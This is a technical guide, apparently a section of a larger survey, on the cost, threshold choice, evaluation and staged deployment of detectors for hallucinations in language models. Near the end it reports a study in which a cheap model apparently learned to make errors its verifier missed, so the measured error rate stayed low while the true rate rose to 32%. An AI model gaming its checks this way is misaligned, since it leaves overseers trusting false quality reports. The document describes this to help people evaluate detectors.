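*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, compares existing benchmarks with a list of properties a good one should have and finds that none has them all. It identifies tests based on retrieved documents as one of the largest gaps, which is also where *OpenHalDet* and PARALLAX disagree most.

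## Costs, thresholds and choosing a method

Setting up a detector requires labels, training and testing, and most of this work must be repeated when the language model changes. Running it can require extra generations, calls to an entailment model or grader, and searches for each response, all while the user waits. A trained probe needs little computation to run, while a method that samples ten more answers needs no training but multiplies the computation for every response.

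### Measured times

*OpenHalDet* timed its detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with a single H800 graphics processor (GPU), averaging over four datasets.

| Detector | Seconds per 100 responses | Extra generations per response | Final scoring per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 | 0.06 ms |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 | 0.8 ms |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 1 | 0.2 ms |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 441.1 | 5 | 51 ms |
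| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 5 | 74 ms |
| Semantic entropy probe | 452.9 | 5 | 0.9 ms |

Generating the samples takes nearly all the time, even though they averaged only 45 tokens. Comparing them for semantic entropy takes about 7 of the 444 seconds. The semantic entropy probe is the slowest entry, apparently because it needs samples to make its training labels. Once trained, it scores a response in under a millisecond. Another sampling method, SAR, is listed at only 5.1 seconds, presumably because the program reused stored samples.

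For Llama 3.3 70B, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports times of 2 ms per response for a classifier that uses token probabilities, 111 ms for SAPLMA and 1.2 seconds for DRIFT. These times exclude obtaining the hidden states, for which the paper gives 9.6 ms per prompt. That figure is the 15.6 seconds needed to load stored states from disk, divided by 1,634 prompts, so it excludes running the model. Running the model adds time when an application passes the finished text through a model again instead of saving the hidden states during generation.

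The same paper reports that SelfCheckGPT with ten samples takes about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt. At that rate, the 1,634 TruthfulQA prompts would have taken 34 hours on the researchers' eight GPUs, yet the paper gives 18 to 24 hours for the entire evaluation of a 70B model. Either SelfCheckGPT ran on only some of the prompts or the ten-minute figure is too high.

A server can generate ten samples in parallel, so the user may wait little longer than for one, but the operator still pays for all ten. *HALT* (2026) points out that SelfCheckGPT cannot give a signal until the extra samples have been generated, whereas a detector based on token probabilities adds very little overhead to the original generation.

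### Published prices

Human checking is the most expensive method. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) puts its cost at about $7.50 per claim in October 2026. Annotators read the question and the full response, inspected possible evidence, and recorded the passage that decided their label. Two other people relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. These two worked from the passages the first annotators had chosen, so agreement might have been lower if they had searched for evidence themselves. At this price, 256 labelled claims cost $1,920, and a response with five claims costs $37.50.

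An LLM grader costs roughly a thousandth as much. In January 2026, *HalluJudge* (2026) reported that checking one code review comment cost an average of $0.009 with Gemini 3 and $0.004 with GPT-5.1. Each check used about 3,000 input tokens and fewer than 90 output tokens. The most accurate prompting strategy, which explores several lines of reasoning, raised the price by between $0.005 and $0.007.

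vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, gave $0.01 to $0.03 and two to five seconds for a check by GPT-4 in December 2025. It gave 76 to 162 ms on an ordinary processor for HaluGate, its own detector, which compares a response with the documents and tool results in the prompt.

Web search adds further cost. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (May 2025) found that SAFE cost $0.49 and took 28 minutes per response. Its verdicts matched people's on 84% of facts. The paper's own method runs one search per fact instead of SAFE's five but agreed with people more often, partly because SAFE's searches returned many duplicates. *Features as Rewards* estimates that its probes are about 90 times cheaper to run than the search-backed grader that labelled their training data.

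### A budget for a million responses a month

The budget below compares a probe, SelfCheckGPT with ten samples and an entailment model, and a retrieval-based check. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Responses.** Each prompt has 500 tokens. Each response has 200 tokens and makes five factual claims.
- **Token prices.** Every language model call costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. These are the GPT-4o mini prices in *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (2025).
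- **Probe.** An open-weight model reads each prompt and response once more to produce the hidden states.
- **Ten samples.** The entailment model takes 0.1 seconds per response, twice *OpenHalDet*'s time for five samples, on a GPU that costs $2.50 an hour.
- **Retrieval.** Each claim needs one search, at $5 per 1,000 searches, and one model check. The check uses 2,819 input and 389 output tokens, the averages that *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* measured for detection with tools.
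- **Upkeep.** The language model changes twice a year. Each time, people check 400 responses for $15,000, and the retrieval pipeline labels 1,000 responses to retrain the probe for $28.

The GPU and search prices are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Monthly cost | Probe | Ten samples | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model calls | $105 | $1,950 | $3,280 |
| Entailment model | – | $70 | – |
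| Searches | – | – | $25,000 |
| Training labels | $5 | – | – |
| Human-checked test sample | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| **Total** | **$2,610** | **$4,520** | **$30,780** |

Testing accounts for nearly all the cost of the probe and more than half the cost of sampling. Skipping the human check would save the most money on the methods whose accuracy is least certain.

The retrieval figure depends mostly on the search fee. If the evidence comes from a company's own documents, there may be no fee, and the total would then fall to about $5,800. At SAFE's measured price, the checks alone would cost $490,000 a month. The sampling figure rises in proportion to the model's price, because the same model has to write the extra answers.

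The budget omits engineering time and the cost of handling flagged responses. A detector with a respectable AUROC can easily flag 385,000 responses a month. If a person spends a dollar's worth of time reviewing each one, the reviews cost more than ten times as much as the most expensive detector in the table.

### What an AUROC means in use

Suppose an application produces 10,000 responses, of which 5%, or 500, are hallucinated. The detector's scores follow a normal distribution for correct responses and another with the same spread, but a higher mean, for hallucinated ones. If the means are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

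$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. To catch 80% of the hallucinations, the threshold must lie 0.84 standard deviations below their mean. The share of correct responses above that threshold is $\Phi(0.84-d)$.

An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to $d=1.19$, so at 80% recall the detector flags $\Phi(-0.35)$, or 36%, of the 9,500 correct responses. It therefore raises about 3,450 false alarms while catching 400 hallucinations. The table repeats the calculation for other detectors at the same recall.

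| AUROC | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5,130 | 7% |
| 0.80 | 3,450 | 10% |
| 0.91 | 1,390 | 22% |
| 0.95 | 650 | 38% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.91, nearly four in five flags are false alarms. Withholding every flagged response would reduce the share of hallucinations among the remaining responses from 5% to 1.2%, but it would also withhold 15% of correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.80, it would withhold 36% of correct answers.

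A detector is hard to judge from its AUROC alone, because its precision also depends on the base rate of hallucinations. At 80% recall, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would have a precision of 49% if 30% of the responses were hallucinated, but only about 10% if 5% were. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about medical images, suggests that a detector with an AUROC above 0.79 is likely to have acceptable precision at 80% recall. That might be true where errors are common, but not at a base rate of 5%.

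Semantic entropy often gives many responses a score of exactly 0, and any threshold flags either all of these responses or none of them. If 30% of hallucinations score 0, the highest possible recall without flagging every response is 70%.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of letting a hallucination through and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of flagging a correct response. If the detector's score is a calibrated probability $p$ that the response is hallucinated, flagging is worthwhile when $p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, which means

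$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The application should then flag even responses that are very probably correct. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Most scores are not calibrated. In that case a developer can try each possible threshold on labelled responses and choose the one with the lowest average cost:

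$$\pi\,(1-r)\,C_{\text{miss}}+(1-\pi)\,f\,C_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the base rate expected in use, $r$ is the recall at that threshold, and $f$ is the share of correct responses flagged. Using the expected base rate matters if the labelled set contains an unusual number of errors.

The next table applies this to the detector with an AUROC of 0.80 and the same 10,000 responses. A false alarm costs one unit.

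| Cost of a miss | Total cost, no detector | Total cost at 80% recall | Lowest total cost | Recall at the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | 3,950 | 2,160 | 30% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 5,450 | 5,380 | 74% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 13,450 | 8,650 | 98% |

When a miss costs only five times as much as a false alarm, running the detector at 80% recall is worse than having no detector, and even the best threshold saves only 14%. When a miss costs 100 times as much, the best threshold flags 79% of the correct responses, and flagging everything would cost only slightly more, at 9,500. A mediocre detector is therefore most useful at cost ratios between these two.

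The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the flagged response. Refusing to answer may lose a customer, a warning label does less harm, and another automatic check may cost three cents. A detector may therefore need a low threshold for sending responses to another check and a high one for withholding them.

Some teams instead choose a threshold to meet a fixed limit. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) sets its threshold so that at most 30% of correct responses raise an alarm, and reports recalls of 66% to 88% on three datasets. If 5% of responses were hallucinated, those figures would give a precision of only 10% to 13%. The endoscopy benchmark prioritizes recall over precision because a clinician reviews the flags. A team with fixed reviewing capacity can flag as many of the highest-scoring responses as it can review.

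Maximising F1 is a common default for choosing a threshold, but F1 doesn't reflect whether missing a hallucination is more serious than flagging a correct response. It also depends on which class counts as positive. Bouchard and Chauhan count correct responses as positive when they tune thresholds. By that convention, if 90% of responses are correct, a detector that never flags anything has an F1 of 0.95. They do advise choosing the final threshold according to the relative seriousness of the two mistakes.

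They also measure a model's accuracy after removing doubtful answers. Keeping only Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers with a confidence above 0.6 raised its accuracy on NQ-Open from 28% to 63%. Reports of this accuracy need to include the share of questions still answered, because a very strict threshold can produce high accuracy while leaving almost every question unanswered.

### Why an unsupervised detector still needs labels

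A team without labels can still choose what share of responses to flag. In the example above, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 that flags the highest-scoring 5% of responses would catch 28% of the hallucinations, with a precision of 28%. A detector no better than chance would flag just as many responses, but its recall and precision would both be 5%. The team can tell the two detectors apart only with labels. Labels can also show that a score tends to be higher for correct responses than for hallucinations.

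Measuring recall takes the most work because it requires looking for errors among responses that the detector passed. Suppose people check 200 of the 3,850 flagged responses and 200 of the 6,150 others. They find 21 hallucinations in the first group and three in the second. Scaling up gives about 404 hallucinations caught and 92 missed, so the estimated recall is 81%. But three errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 4.3%, and that uncertainty alone would allow a recall of roughly 60% to 96%.

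Sampling responses by score is more efficient for estimating precision than simple random sampling, as long as the calculation weights each score group by its share of all responses. A simple random sample of 400 responses would contain only about 20 hallucinations.

### A test plan

A developer can test a detector on the application's own data as follows:

1. **Collect free generations.** Use real questions, the production prompt and the usual sampling settings, and let the model write its own answers. Keep all answers to the same question, and its paraphrases, in one part of the data.
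2. **Have people check a sample.** Write down first whether "hallucinated" means false or unsupported by the source, and how to treat refusals. Have two people label some of the same responses. An LLM grader can label the rest if it agrees with them closely enough.
3. **Run simple baselines.** Score the responses by length and, where available, by average token probability. Train one text classifier on the question alone and another on the question and response. A probe that can't beat these is not worth the extra access it needs.
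4. **Calculate confidence intervals.** Draw questions from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Recalculate the result, repeat this 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95%. To compare two detectors, calculate the difference between them on each draw.
5. **Test the chosen threshold.** Choose it on one part of the data and measure precision, recall and delay on another. Include the slowest 5% of responses, since an average can hide long waits.
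6. **Repeat the test after each change.** This includes changes to the model, prompt or document collection. Between changes, have people check a small random sample regularly.

Step 2 can overturn a choice made from published results. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two ready-made detectors, LettuceDetect and HHEM, on a legal chatbot. Both caught at least 97% of the hallucinations, but their precision was 31% and 28%. The chatbot often asked questions, made suggestions or used common sense, and the detectors tended to flag these. A detector designed for the application had 55% precision and caught 81% of the hallucinations.

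For step 4, *OpenHalDet* gives an idea of the sample sizes involved. SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.83 on 1,964 TriviaQA responses (95% interval 0.81 to 0.84) and 0.75 on 154 TruthfulQA responses (0.68 to 0.82). These intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of test questions, so retraining the probe or relabelling the data could add more.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also shuffle the test labels and check that the AUROC falls to about 0.5. This can't reveal a flawed test, because shuffled labels give 0.5 on average whatever the detector has learned. A more useful check is to assign each question a random label, give that label to all its answers, and retrain the detector. If the test AUROC is clearly above 0.5, the same questions have probably ended up in both the training and test sets.

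The AUROC also gives little information about performance at strict thresholds. *HalluGuard* (2026) therefore reports recall when the detector wrongly flags only 5% or 10% of correct responses. At the 5% limit, SAPLMA had noticeably lower recall than the paper's own method.

### Staged detection

Running a cheap detector first and an expensive one only on suspicious responses can save much of the cost. If the stages cost $c_1,c_2,\dots,c_k$ per response, and stage $j$ passes on a share $\beta_j$ of what it receives, the average cost is

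$$C=c_1+\beta_1c_2+\beta_1\beta_2c_3+\dots$$

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses this formula to show that running detectors in stages never costs more than running every detector on every response. A fairer comparison is with running the last detector alone. Two stages cost less than that only if $c_1+\beta_1c_2<c_2$, so a first stage that passes nearly every response to the second can make the system more expensive.

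The same paper estimates that its staged method costs 72% as much as running all the detectors, with 43% of queries going past the first stage. If the first stage were free, as the paper describes it, the cost would be 43% or less. The paper also states that the first stage settles 75% of queries, which would leave 25% for the next stage, not 43%.

In the million-response budget, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 and a recall of 80% would send 38.5% of responses to the retrieval check. Suppose that check catches 90% of the hallucinations it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the correct responses, and that the two stages make independent mistakes. The results, leaving out the human-checked sample, would be:

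| | Retrieval check on everything | Probe, then retrieval check |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly running cost | $28,300 | $11,000 |
| Hallucinations caught | 90% | 72% |
| False alarms per 10,000 responses | 950 | 345 |
| Precision | 32% | 51% |

The second stage can't catch an error that the first stage missed. Lowering the probe's threshold until it catches 95% of the hallucinations would raise the whole system's recall to 86%, but it would also raise the cost to about $19,600. If the first stage measures agreement between samples, it will rarely send the second stage errors that the model repeats in every sample.

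*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage check that DoorDash, a delivery company, has used on a chatbot that helps its couriers. The company first tried a more sophisticated checking model, but that model was slow and used too many tokens. The first stage of the replacement slides a window along the relevant help article and measures how similar each segment is to the response. If no segment is similar enough, an LLM grader examines the response, the articles and the conversation. A response that fails this second check does not reach the courier, and the system can try again or hand the conversation to a person.

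DoorDash reports that the system reduced hallucinations by 90%. The post does not describe how the company measured this or how many good responses the system blocked. The first stage uses a similarity score, so it can miss a changed date or amount. Delay remained a drawback because the system checks each response after writing it and may then write another.

A first stage can also classify the question instead of the answer. HaluGate, which *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes, begins with a classifier that decides whether a request needs fact-checking. Between 40% and 60% of requests skip the remaining stages, which reduces the average computation per request in proportion. These include requests for creative writing and code generation. Skipping code generation is risky if calls to nonexistent functions count as hallucinations.

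Cherif tested a router that estimates the risk of each response and then chooses a detector. It sent 40% of responses to an entailment model and the rest to methods that use several samples, which cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7. The router's AUROC was 0.634, compared with 0.688 for the best single method. Cherif trained the risk classifier on the full benchmark results, so 0.634 may be too high.

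Staged systems need an independent check on their measured error rates. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) studied systems in which a cheap model answers first, a verifier decides which answers to accept, and the cheap model learns from those decisions. The error rate measured through the verifier stayed at about 3%, while the true error rate of the delivered answers reached 32%. The cheap model had apparently learned to make errors that the verifier missed. The paper recommends regularly labelling a small sample without using the verifier.

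*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) adds that a claim nobody could verify should not count as supported. It recommends sending such claims to retrieval or an expert, asking the user to clarify, or declining to answer. It also recommends testing the whole system, including the workload it creates, rather than each detector separately.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether a reference exists, since a detector that only measures uncertainty can't replace evidence. It then depends on access to the model, the number of labels and how long a user can wait. Every option in the table also needs a human-checked test sample. "Few" in the labels column means that this sample is the only labelled data.

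| Reference | Access to the model | Labels | Time allowed | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source document | Text only | Few | Under a second | An entailment model or a ready-made faithfulness classifier |
| Source document | Text only | Few | A few seconds | A similarity or entailment check first, then an LLM grader on the responses that fail |
| Searchable evidence | Text only | Few | Minutes, or after delivery | Splitting into claims, with one search per claim |
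| Searchable evidence | Hidden states | A few hundred | Seconds on average | A probe first, then a search for the responses it flags |
| None | Hidden states | A few hundred from the same application | Almost none | A probe, kept only if it beats token probabilities |
| None | Token probabilities | Few | Almost none | Average or minimum token probability |
| None | Text only | 100 or more | A few seconds | Logistic regression on sample agreement and self-evaluation |
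| None | Text only | Few | A few seconds | Semantic entropy for short answers, SelfCheckGPT for long ones |
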